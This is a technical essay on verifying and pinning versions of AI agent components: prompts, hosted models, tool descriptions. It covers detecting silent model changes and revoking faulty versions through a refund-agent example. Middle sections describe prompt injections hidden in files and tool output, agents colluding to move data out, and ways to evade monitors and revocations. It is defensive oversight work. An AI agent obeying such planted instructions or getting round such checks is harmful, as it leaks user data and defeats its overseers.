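The payment service would accept an agent if an approved test program had produced the statement, the agent's evidence matched every configuration value in the statement, and the score reached a threshold. Nobody at the service would need to read prompt 15. The service would still keep an allow-list, but of tests instead of prompts, and it could write the test itself. Writing its own test addresses the third premise of signer trust, because the test can focus on large refunds even if the retailer's reviewers don't.

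The matching requirement also excludes untested combinations, but each of the 36 possible combinations that include prompt 15 then needs a separate test.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit. They ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor matches the run without an enclave. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

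Speed was a bigger problem. The model ran at 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave and 202 on the graphics processor. If a refund test had 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, testing one combination would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the graphics processor. The enclave prototype ran the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that graphics processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build that version.

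### How much change a result survives

A policy that compares hashes voids the result after any change, so it's natural to want to ignore changes below some size.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since the retailer can remove the confirmation instruction by deleting one sentence. Measuring the effect would give better evidence, but that requires running the test again, which makes the old result unnecessary. An exemption therefore makes sense only if somebody can explain in advance why the change can't affect the outcome. A corrected comment in the loop code might qualify, as might the current date if measured code inserts it into an unchanged prompt template.

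Schnabl and colleagues allow one large exemption themselves. Their system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so that a provider can deploy the full model and cite the compressed model's audit as an approximation. Their own scores show how far this can be trusted:

| Measure | Compressed model, in the enclave | Full-precision model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
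| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The two runs also differed in how much text the model could read at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. For knowledge questions, the compressed model's result is a rough substitute at best. The toxicity rates are much closer, at 12 and 13 toxic responses to 500 prompts, but a test can't show that two versions are equally safe when the events that matter are this rare.

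An unchanged version can also get different scores. In two further runs outside the enclave, the same compressed model answered 52.6% and 48.6% of the knowledge questions correctly. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to random sampling. With a pass mark of 52%, one of the three runs would have passed. If a retailer could repeat the test and present only its best result, it would have a good chance of getting a borderline agent accepted, so the payment service should fix the number of runs beforehand or require the results of every run.

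If the refund agent handles all 500 test requests correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 60 of every 10,000 large refunds would be paid without confirmation. The 0.6% figure holds only if real requests resemble the test requests, and a fraudster will look for requests that don't.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its score stays stable, as happened across the releases of Qwen Code. A refund test that counted only correct decisions would not detect that an agent had begun to look up twice as many customer records.

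Jin and colleagues present their measured guardrail as the more flexible choice, because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested instead of rerunning a full audit. The test results still apply when the prompt changes, because the guardrail hasn't changed. But those results measure how well the guardrail recognises bad output, and a new prompt can make bad output more common.

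The payment service could give an agent with a signed but untested prompt a credential for refunds of up to $50, and raise the limit when a matching test result arrives. A wording fix would then reach customers on the day of release, and the sums at risk before the result arrives would be small.

### Judging properties instead of versions

Two proposals from 2004 base a verifier's decision on what software does instead of which version it is. In semantic remote attestation, which Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed, a trusted virtual machine runs the program and reports on properties that it can check or enforce. The verifier has to recognise the virtual machine but not every program that runs on it. In property-based attestation, which Sadeghi and Stüble described, a trusted party certifies that certain configurations have a stated property. The verifier accepts any configuration with the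 right certificate and may never receive its hash.

The payment service's policy would ideally require the property "asks for confirmation before paying a large refund". For conventional code, a virtual machine can enforce some properties mechanically, such as a ban on certain operations. This kind of check doesn't work for a prompt, because the prompt's effect depends on how the model responds. Anyone certifying the property for prompt 15 would have to rely on reading and testing the prompt, so the certificate would be no stronger than a signed review or test result.

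*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that observes the behaviour of AI agents on shared scientific computing clusters rather than predicting it. AEGIS addresses the case where an authorised agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a file or a tool's output. The agent's credentials are valid and its configuration is approved, so it would pass both an allow-list and a signature check.

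AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile, tied to its job on the cluster, that limits which files it may use, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may call, what computing resources it may consume and how data may move between projects. A person can write the profile, start from a template or let a language model derive it from the task. A collector on each machine watches six kinds of system call, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, send data or start other programs. By default, it sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another soon reads. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent's job, cuts off its access to files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

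Li and colleagues staged four attacks, three times each, and AEGIS detected every one about half a second after it began:

| Attack | Data sent out before detection (median) |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes |
| Hidden instructions in a compromised tool's output | 519 bytes |
| Several agents cooperating to move data out | 503 bytes |

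The detection delay follows from the reporting interval, because the researchers started each attack halfway through an interval. With a report every 10 seconds, detection took 5 seconds. With a report every second, the central verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The collector's overhead depends on the workload, and it added 28% to the running time in stress tests that only read files.

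The detection rate is limited evidence because it rests on only four attacks, and the same researchers designed both the attacks and the checks. In a separate simulation, they removed four specialised checks one at a time, and each removal let one attack through. One of these checks, a search for known malicious phrases, is off by default in AEGIS, so the default settings would have caught three of the four simulated attacks. A policy that only listed permitted file paths caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

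The guarantee also depends on the profile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile fails to restrict does not count as a violation, and they recommend human review where the stakes are high. Someone therefore still has to approve the profile, although one based on the agent's task shouldn't need an update for every new prompt. They also assume that the operating system kernel and the collector are trustworthy. If both run on the retailer's machine, the payment service would need TEE evidence for them, or the retailer could send it invented reports.

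For the refund agent, AEGIS could catch a leak of customer data to an unlisted address, whichever prompt the agent runs. But the 50 bytes that escaped in the fastest case could contain a 32-byte secret key, and half a second is long enough to pay a refund. The collector also can't distinguish a refund of $20 from one of $2,000, because the agent sends the amount over an encrypted connection. The payment service receives the amount, so it could ask the customer directly to confirm each large refund before paying. That rule would work for prompts 11, 15 and 16.

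## Pinning a version, and what a pin guarantees

Approving a version helps only if the approved name keeps referring to the same thing. A hash guarantees this, but when the payment service approves a hosted model by name, the model's provider decides what that name refers to.

A pin is a reference to one exact version. An alias, such as "latest", is a name that its owner can redirect to another version. A version range, such as "2.3 or later but below 3", lets the software that installs the component choose among several versions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offers both a dated name, `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and the alias `gpt-5.5`, which points to it. An agent gets the same model under either name until OpenAI redirects the alias.

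### Three pins on one model

The retailer pins the model in the agent's configuration. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, lets users set the model with the `model` entry in `config.toml`, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*. The agent requests the pinned version until someone edits the file.

The provider promises that a dated version will stay the same. OpenAI calls its dated versions snapshots and says they keep a model's performance and behavior consistent. For a hosted model, the retailer has to take the provider's word for this.

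The payment service pins the model by accepting only certain names or hashes in its appraisal policy. It refuses a credential to any agent whose evidence shows a different one. An agent that changes its model after receiving a credential can still use that credential until it expires.

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's configuration | The version the agent requests | What the provider serves under that name |
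| Provider's dated version | What the provider serves, if it keeps its promise | Which version the retailer requests |
| Payment service's policy | Which versions can get a credential | The model behind an accepted name |

If the retailer's configuration and the payment service's policy both contain the alias `gpt-5.5`, the two values will match at every appraisal, even after OpenAI redirects the alias to a model that neither company has tested. The policy should therefore accept only names that the provider has promised not to redirect. If the retailer holds the weights itself, both companies can pin a hash of the weights instead of relying on the provider's promise.

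### Names that change their meaning

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes OpenAI made to models without renaming them. On 28 May 2026, it changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some ChatGPT requests, and by mistake it also lowered the "Extended" setting. Until OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later, people who selected the same model and setting got less reasoning than before.

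A setting can also work like an alias. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ShaggyBeats complained about getting a different model without warning. According to a reply, GPT-5.6 Sol now powered ChatGPT's Medium, High and Extra High reasoning options on eligible plans.

Google says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so developers get new models without changing their code. Google can also redirect a name that looks fixed. Releasebot, which collects announcements from software makers, reports in its *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* that Google has routed requests for `gemini-embedding-2-preview` to `gemini-embedding-2` since 6 November 2026. Requests from an application still configured with the old name would still succeed.

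You can't reliably tell from a model name's form whether it could later refer to a different version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* includes names with a date, such as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, and names without one, such as `claude-opus-4-8`. Before approving an undated name, the payment service should check how the provider defines it.

Routine upgrades can replace a pin with an alias. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, a set of instructions for updating existing code, uses the alias `gpt-5.5` as its default replacement. The instructions include an exception for model names that a developer may have pinned on purpose, for example in tests.

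### How providers retire versions

A pin on a hosted model works only while the provider still runs that version. The three providers' documentation gives these rules:

| Provider | Stated notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get as little as 2 weeks | The standard API no longer accepts them |
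| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google | A retirement date for each version in its table of stable models | They typically return a "404" (not found) error |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. These models appear to qualify for six months' notice but got three, and OpenAI's schedule doesn't explain why.

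Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. Its notices in January and June 2025 allowed about six months, while the five from December 2025 to September 2026 allowed 60 to 62 days. A retailer should therefore plan for the minimum of 60 days. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, which helps with planning further ahead.

A deprecation notice may not include an end date. Google deprecated its image model `gemini-3.1-flash-image` on 6 October 2026 and recommended a replacement without announcing a shutdown date. Google uses "retired" only for versions it has permanently deactivated, so the payment service shouldn't treat "deprecated" and "retired" as the same status.

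It may also be unclear what happens to an alias when its target shuts down. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` shut down. OpenAI's schedule now gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026. The recommended replacement has also changed from GPT-5.4 mini, which the developer's question mentions, to GPT-6.1 Terra, so a retailer that had already tested GPT-5.4 mini might want to test again.

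Other companies that host the same model may follow different timetables. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates, so Anthropic's don't apply there. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice for models on its platform, but it may follow the provider's schedule for commercial models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The retailer therefore needs to record where it gets a model as well as the model's name.

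### Two end dates for GPT-5.5

In September 2026, OpenAI gave four weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October, for every subscription plan. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI removed the model on the planned date. According to its release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change does not affect API access. In mid-November, OpenAI's schedule of API shutdowns still did not list the main GPT-5.5 model. If OpenAI keeps to its six-month rule, that version will stay in the API until at least May 2027.

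GPT-4o already has two known end dates. OpenAI (2026) announced its removal from ChatGPT in February 2026, 11 months before the API shutdown.

| Model | Where it is offered | End date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | API | None announced by mid-November 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview | API | 1 February 2027 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
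| GPT-4o | API | 14 January 2027 |

If the refund agent had pinned GPT-5.5 through the API, the October retirement would not have affected it. The payment service would have refused an agent that was still working normally if it had removed GPT-5.5 from its policy in response to the news. But an agent running on Codex with a ChatGPT subscription would have had to change models that day.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its release there. OpenAI expects to keep retiring models that are two generations old, so future versions may not last long in ChatGPT either.

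### Detecting a silent change

If a provider changes a model without changing its name, the retailer's evidence stays the same, so the retailer can only look for differences in the model's answers.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether an API is serving the same model as a reference copy. An auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each prompt, and calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the auditor concludes that the API is serving something else. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove dishonesty,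 because a host may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up.

This test needs a reference copy, which the retailer doesn't have for a closed model such as GPT-5.5. The retailer can instead save a set of answers when it approves the model and compare later answers with them. This may reveal a change made after approval, but not one the provider made earlier.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. They found that methods that examine only a model's output text have trouble detecting subtle changes, such as compression, and substitutions that affect only some requests. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word works better, but many APIs don't provide them.

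Suppose the refund agent's approved model handles 96% of test requests correctly and its unannounced replacement handles 92%. The retailer compares results for 500 requests from the day of approval with results for 500 new ones. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, it has about a 76% chance of detecting the drop, but daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm every three years, but the chance of detecting the drop on a given day would fall to about 27%.

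If the provider substituted the model in only one request out of ten, accuracy would drop by 0.4 percentage points. At the 5% false-alarm rate, the retailer would need about 36,000 requests in each sample to have the same 76% chance of detecting the drop.

A passed test is weak evidence that nothing has changed, so these tests are more useful for starting an investigation than for deciding whether to issue a credential. After a failed test, the payment service could lower the agent's refund limit while the retailer contacts the provider.

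### Pinning tool descriptions

The agent receives a tool's description in full, so the retailer can hash it even though someone else wrote it. A server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can return a different description at the next request. The protocol's 2025 specification includes a notification that the server's list of tools has changed, but a dishonest operator can omit it, and the notification doesn't require anyone to approve the new description. A version number from the public MCP registry can't replace a hash, because the registry's records don't contain the tool definitions.

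Approving a server by name gives little protection. In August 2025, the security firm Check Point reported that the code editor Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server only once. Someone with access to the project's files could later change the command in the server's configuration entry, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Cursor fixed this by requiring new approval after any change to the entry.

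MCP-Scan, which Invariant Labs released in 2025, pins the content instead. It stores hashes of tool descriptions and warns the user if a later scan finds a different one. A separate scan may come too late for the refund agent, which could read a changed description before the next scan. The agent's loop code should therefore check the list itself:

1. It fetches the tool list from the server.
2. It writes each tool's name, description and argument format as JSON, with the keys in a fixed order.
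3. It hashes the result and compares it with the approved hash for that tool.
4. It passes the tool to the model only if the hashes match.

The retailer also has to decide what happens after a mismatch. The safest response is to stop the agent until someone has read the new description. The agent could instead continue without the tool, which would be acceptable for parcel tracking but not for looking up orders.

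A third option is to give the model the old, approved description and keep using the server. This works if the operator has only reworded the text. If the tool now expects different arguments, the agent's calls may fail or have unintended effects, so the loop code should allow this only if the argument format is unchanged.

### What pins cost

Pinning an agent to a model version reduces the risk that it moves to a new model without anyone noticing, but the agent may stop working on the date that version is retired. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, published by the automation platform Make, warned customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to select a different model in each affected workflow.

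Pins also preserve flaws. If the retailer pins prompt 11, the agent will keep paying large refunds without confirmation until someone changes the pin. A moving name brings in corrections automatically, but it can bring in new flaws too. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted a GPT-4o update that had made the model's answers overly agreeable. Users of the moving version received both the faulty update and the correction, whereas an agent pinned to an earlier version would have received neither.

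An upgrade to one part can make another part's pin unusable. The refund agent's configuration sets a temperature of 0.2, but Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude 4.7 or a later model sets a temperature other than the default. To use one of these models, the retailer would have to leave the temperature out. The payment service would then reject the agent, because the service requires a temperature between 0 and 0.3. The service would need to allow a missing temperature only for those models, since a general exception would let other agents avoid the limit.

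Anthropic's 60-day notice period limits how much the retailer can test. A replacement model adds 48 combinations of prompt, tool list and sampling settings, so the retailer would have to finish almost one a day to test them all. It could reduce this work by withdrawing older prompts and tool lists before it changes the model.

For an agent that pays out money, the protection is usually worth this effort. The retailer knows a retirement date in advance and can avoid most outages by testing a replacement early, but it gets no warning of a silent change.

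### A lock file for the refund agent

Software developers often specify a version range and let an installation tool choose from it. The tool then records its choice in a lock file, so that every machine installs the same version. The retailer can do the same for all the parts of its agent:

```
{
  "release": 31,
  "model": {
    "platform": "provider-api",
    "name": "model-a-2026-05-01"
  },
  "prompt": {
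    "release": 12,
    "template": "sha256:e49b..."
  },
  "tools": {
    "look_up_order":  {"hash": "sha256:08fa...",
                       "on_mismatch": "stop"},
    "confirm_refund": {"hash": "sha256:5d21...",
                       "on_mismatch": "stop"},
    "track_parcel":   {"hash": "sha256:c3e7...",
                       "on_mismatch": "drop"}
  },
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0.2},
  "loop_code": {
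    "version": "2.3.4",
    "hash": "sha256:9a16..."
  }
}
```

The names and shortened hashes are invented. If the retailer signs this file, the loop code can use it as the configuration manifest and check each part against it. The model entry has no hash, so the payment service can see that this pin relies on the provider's promise.

The retailer must hold the prompt's text to complete the prompt entry. OpenAI has let developers store reusable prompts on its servers, but that feature ends on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends moving the text into the application's code. Moving it there makes the prompt easier to measure.

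The lock file omits the model's retirement date because adding or correcting a date would change the file's hash, and the payment service might then have to approve a configuration in which nothing important had changed. The retailer can keep the date in a separate record and update it automatically. OpenAI's API, for instance, has an optional `shutdown_date` field for each model, which a program can check every day.

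With this file in place, changes by other parties would have the following effects:

| Change | Effect on the agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the loop code publishes version 2.3.5 | None | The retailer decides whether to adopt it in release 32 |
| The order server's operator rewrites a description | The agent stops when it next fetches the tool list | The retailer reviews the text and, if it is acceptable, issues release 32 for approval |
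| The provider redirects an alias | None, because the file contains no alias | None |
| The provider retires the pinned model | Requests fail | The retailer should already have moved to a tested replacement |
| The provider changes the model under its dated name | The agent may behave differently, but the evidence stays the same | The retailer compares new answers with those it saved at approval |

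## Withdrawing a version, and reaching agents already running

A lock file keeps the refund agent on approved versions, but an approved version can turn out to be faulty. The payment service can edit its policy in minutes, and agents running the faulty version then can't get a new credential. But an agent that already has a credential may keep paying refunds for hours.

### Expiry, deprecation, withdrawal and revocation

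A version can come to an end in several ways, with different consequences for an appraisal policy:

| Event | Who decides | What happens to the version |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Whoever set the date in advance | Approval lapses, if something checks the date |
| Deprecation | The maker | It keeps working, but the maker advises people to move to another |
| Withdrawal | The vendor | A hosted model stops answering, but existing copies of a file still work |
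| Revocation | The verifier's owner | It may keep running, but it no longer passes appraisal |

Any of these can happen without the others. If the retailer withdraws prompt 11 from its own servers, a machine that misses the update will keep running its copy. The payment service can stop that machine from getting credentials only by revoking the prompt. It can also revoke prompt 11 while the retailer still considers it current.

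Some systems ignore expiry dates, including UEFI Secure Boot, which PC firmware uses to refuse unapproved boot software. A Microsoft certificate that Secure Boot relies on expired on 27 June 2026, but the security company ESET points out that PCs still accept boot loaders signed with it unless somebody has revoked those boot loaders.

### Revocation by hash and by signer

Secure Boot keeps a list of trusted certificates and hashes, `db`, and a list of forbidden ones, `dbx`. A boot program runs only if `db` covers it and `dbx` does not. The forbidden list is needed because one certificate in `db` can cover many programs, so deleting it can't exclude just one of them. A policy that accepts only individual hashes doesn't need a forbidden list, since removing a hash excludes only the program it identifies.

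For years, Microsoft revoked boot software mostly by hash. BootHole, a flaw in the GRUB boot loader that became public in 2020, showed how quickly this could use up the space for revocations. According to *SBAT.md*, a design document for shim, the small boot loader that most Linux systems use with Secure Boot, BootHole added 150 hashes and 3 certificates to the forbidden list. They took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs typically reserve for revocations. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, which left room for only one more incident of that size.

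The list grew so quickly because many organisations had signed their own builds of GRUB, often in several versions, and each build had its own hash. Builds are also easy to miss. *Booting With Caution* (Demirkapi, 2024) advises people looking for new bugs to search for unrevoked variants of revoked programs.

Revoking a certificate takes one entry, but it blocks everything signed with the matching key. Each Microsoft certificate used to sign other companies' boot software generally covers a year of programs, so revoking one would also disable harmless programs and drivers. Revoking a certificate works better when it has a narrower purpose, such as one that a Linux vendor uses only for its own boot loader.

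### Revocation by generation number

Shim's developers designed a newer method, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), after BootHole. Each boot program contains signed metadata with its component's name and a generation number, which developers raise when they fix a security flaw. The PC stores a minimum generation number for each component, and shim won't load any program below it.

The maintainers revoke every GRUB build of generation 3 or lower by changing one number from 3 to 4. When they find the next flaw, they change the 4 to a 5, so the revocation list doesn't get longer. The number of entries depends on how many components have had a revocation, not on how many builds of each exist.

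A vendor can also have a number of its own, for mistakes that affect only its product. In shim's example, a company called Vendor C ships a modified version of GRUB:

| Event | Numbers in Vendor C's latest program | Minimum the PC enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GRUB 3, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 3 |
| All vendors fix a flaw in GRUB | GRUB 4, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 4 |
| Vendor C corrects an error it made while adding that fix | GRUB 4, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 4 and Vendor C 2 |
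| All vendors fix another flaw in GRUB | GRUB 5, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 5 |

No other company has to publish a new release because of Vendor C's error. In the last row, the maintainers can drop the separate minimum for Vendor C, because GRUB 5 already excludes the faulty build. Vendor C must still never lower its own number, since some PCs may be enforcing an older list.

shim also recommends raising a product's minimum above its last release when support ends. People generally stop looking for flaws in unsupported software, so the absence of known flaws is no longer reassuring.

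### Three ways to revoke prompt 11

The payment service could use any of these methods against prompt 11:

| Method | Change to the policy | What the change excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Remove the hash of prompt 11 | Prompt 11 |
| Signer | Stop accepting the retailer's signing key | Every prompt signed with that key |
| Generation number | Raise the minimum | Prompt 11 and every prompt with the same number or a lower one |

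Revocation by hash is precise, and it takes one deletion if the evidence has a separate claim for the prompt. In a list of combined hashes, prompt 11 occurs in 36 entries, and the service has to find and delete all of them. Revoking the signer makes sense if somebody has stolen the retailer's key, but it would be excessive for one bad prompt, because agents on prompt 12 would also lose access until the retailer signed that prompt again with a new key.

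A generation number suits a flaw in all earlier versions, like the missing confirmation instruction. It should be separate from the release number, because most new prompts don't fix a security flaw. If prompt 11 has generation 1 and prompts 12 to 14 have generation 2, raising the minimum to 2 excludes prompt 11 but still allows the others.

The method is less convenient when only a middle release is faulty. Suppose prompt 13 drops the confirmation instruction by mistake, and prompt 14 restores it and is marked generation 3. A minimum generation of 3 excludes prompt 13, but it also excludes prompt 12, which was sound. The service would do better to remove the hash of prompt 13.

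### Getting the revocation to the verifier

A revocation has no effect until the verifier receives it, and with Secure Boot every PC is its own verifier. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* describes three routes for updates to the forbidden list. Windows gets them from Microsoft, device makers follow the copy on the UEFI Forum's website, and Linux users get them through a separate firmware service. Binarly found that the UEFI Forum had been distributing an outdated copy for six months.

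According to shim's *Delivering Sbat Revocations*, a new build of shim contains the latest SBAT revocations, but administrators have to opt in to them. If somebody turns Secure Boot off, shim clears the revocations already applied.

The software that enforces a withdrawal method must also be new enough to support it. ESET found 11 old boot loaders, all signed through Microsoft, that predate SBAT and do not enforce its minimums. Microsoft therefore had to revoke them by hash, which it did on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET reported them.

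The payment service has a much easier task because it runs the verifier itself and has only one policy to change. If several payment companies appraised the same agent, each with its own copy of the policy, the copies could fall out of sync, as the Secure Boot lists did.

### Revocation by support status

A policy can also accept whatever versions the vendor currently supports. Confidential Space, the Google service for running containers in TEEs, has offered this since 27 March 2023, as Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* record. Google labels each release of the system image with its support status, and a policy can require a label instead of a version number. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* defines the labels, which give these results:

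| System image | Labels | Policy requires STABLE | Policy requires LATEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest release | LATEST, STABLE, USABLE | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older release that Google still supports and monitors for vulnerabilities | STABLE, USABLE | Accepted | Refused |
| Release that Google no longer supports | USABLE | Refused | Refused |
| Release with preview features, for testing only | EXPERIMENTAL | Refused | Refused |
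| Debug release | None | Refused | Refused |

When Google ends support for an image, it removes the STABLE label. Every policy that requires the label then rejects the image, and no customer has to edit anything.

Requiring LATEST is stricter, but it can interrupt healthy workloads. An image keeps that label for about a month, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*. The default token refreshes hourly, so a workload that passed at 10:00 can fail at 11:00 if Google published a new image in between. Google therefore advises against requiring LATEST for long-running workloads.

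Requiring a label saves work because the vendor decides when a version has become unacceptable. Relying on the vendor's decision, like trusting a signer, is easier to justify for a system image than for the refund agent's prompt.

### Unknown versions and known bad ones

If the payment service deletes prompt 11 from its allow-list, the verifier returns the same result for prompt 11 as for a prompt nobody has seen before, even though the two cases need different responses.

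An unknown prompt is more likely to be an update the retailer forgot to announce than an attack. The service can refuse a new credential or issue one with a low refund limit, and in either case ask the retailer for the prompt's text. It has no particular reason to suspect refunds the retailer's agents have already paid.

When the service already has the text of a bad prompt and the fault is known, asking the retailer for an explanation before acting would only prolong the risk. The service should refuse to issue new credentials, cancel existing ones and tell the retailer which version to install. It should also review large refunds that agents on prompt 11 have paid.

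To distinguish these cases, the service has to keep each revoked hash on record with the reason and the date. The verifier can then report the reason, for example through the AR4SI grades, which separate unrecognised files from files with known flaws.

A policy must not let operators evade a revocation by using an unknown prompt. If the payment service refused known bad prompts but gave unknown ones a normal credential, a dishonest operator could add a space to prompt 11. The edited prompt would count as unknown, and the agent would get its credential with the flaw intact. A forbidden list therefore helps the service choose a response, but the policy still needs an allow-list or a low limit for everything else.

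### When a warning with a deadline is better

Refusing a withdrawn version immediately can do more damage than the flaw it is meant to contain. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that some vendors' updates that year caused failures on dual-boot computers. Shim's developers estimated the planning and testing for the BootHole vulnerability at many person-months, multiplied by the number of organisations and devices involved.

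Suppose prompt 12 makes the agent quote the wrong delivery time for refunds. That will annoy customers, but nobody loses money. If the payment service refused prompt 12 immediately, all refunds would stop until the retailer installed prompt 13. The service can instead accept prompt 12 until Friday and include a warning in each result. A deadline is reasonable if the possible loss is small, the retailer needs time to install a replacement, and attackers can't exploit the flaw.

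The missing confirmation in prompt 11 fails the last of these tests, because a fraudster who knows about it can ask for large refunds until the deadline. The service can immediately refuse large refunds from agents on prompt 11 but allow small ones until Friday, so most customers are still served while the retailer updates its machines.

The deadline has to apply to credentials as well as appraisals. If the policy accepts prompt 12 until noon on Friday and a credential lasts eight hours, an agent appraised at 11:59 can keep working until 19:59. The service can prevent this by making each credential expire after eight hours or at the deadline, whichever comes first.

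Somebody must also enforce the deadline. If the service extends it whenever a retailer is late, retailers will learn that they can ignore the warning.

### How long a revoked prompt can keep working

Suppose the payment service revokes prompt 11 at 09:00. Its verifier fetches a new copy of the policy every 60 minutes, an attestation result is valid for 5 minutes, and a credential allows an 8-hour session. In the worst case, events unfold as follows:

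1. The verifier fetched the old policy just before 09:00, so it goes on accepting prompt 11 until 10:00.
2. Just before 10:00, it signs a passing result for an agent on prompt 11. The result is valid until 10:05.
3. Just before 10:05, the agent presents the result and gets a credential.
4. The credential expires at 18:05.

The delay is 60 minutes + 5 minutes + 8 hours = 9 hours 5 minutes. If the agent pays 20 large refunds an hour, it can pay about 180 in that time.

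The typical delay is shorter than the maximum. If honest agents renew their credentials at evenly spread times, a credential has four hours left on average when the service revokes the prompt. A full hour's delay in fetching the policy lets one agent in eight renew for another eight hours, which raises the average to five. A dishonest operator can time the renewal to get close to the maximum delay.

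The possible remedies reduce the worst case by very different amounts:

| Remedy | Policy delay | Result lifetime | Session | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 5 min | 8 h | 9 h 5 min |
| Results valid for 1 minute | 60 min | 1 min | 8 h | 9 h 1 min |
| Pushed policy updates | Seconds | 5 min | 8 h | About 8 h 5 min |
| One-hour sessions | 60 min | 5 min | 1 h | 2 h 5 min |
| Fresh check for each refund | 60 min | None | None | 1 h |
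| Pushed updates and a fresh check for each refund | Seconds | None | None | Seconds |

Shortening the result's lifetime saves only four minutes, because the agent needs the result just once, to get its credential. A shorter lifetime would matter more if the agent had to present a result with every refund.

In a pushed update, the payment service sends the new policy to its verifier at once instead of waiting for the next fetch. This removes a delay of up to an hour for agents that haven't yet been appraised, but it doesn't affect sessions that have already started. The message can also get lost, so the verifier should keep its hourly fetch as a fallback. If the verifier keeps using its old policy whenever a fetch fails, the delay has no upper limit, so it should stop signing results once its policy reaches a certain age.

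With a fresh check, the agent sends new evidence for each refund, and the verifier appraises it before the service pays. The session and the result's lifetime then no longer add to the delay, but the hour's delay remains because the verifier may still have the old policy. If Omega's 0.2 seconds for attesting a request is a fair guide, a customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice the check.

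The payment service can also cancel credentials without asking for new evidence. It can record the prompt's hash when it issues each credential and, because it sees every refund request, refuse all credentials issued for prompt 11 after the revocation. Until the verifier has the new policy, the service also has to check new results against the revoked hash. Cancellation is fast and takes little work, but it relies on what the agent was running at appraisal, so an agent that passed with prompt 12 and then switched back to prompt 11 would keep its credential.

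### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

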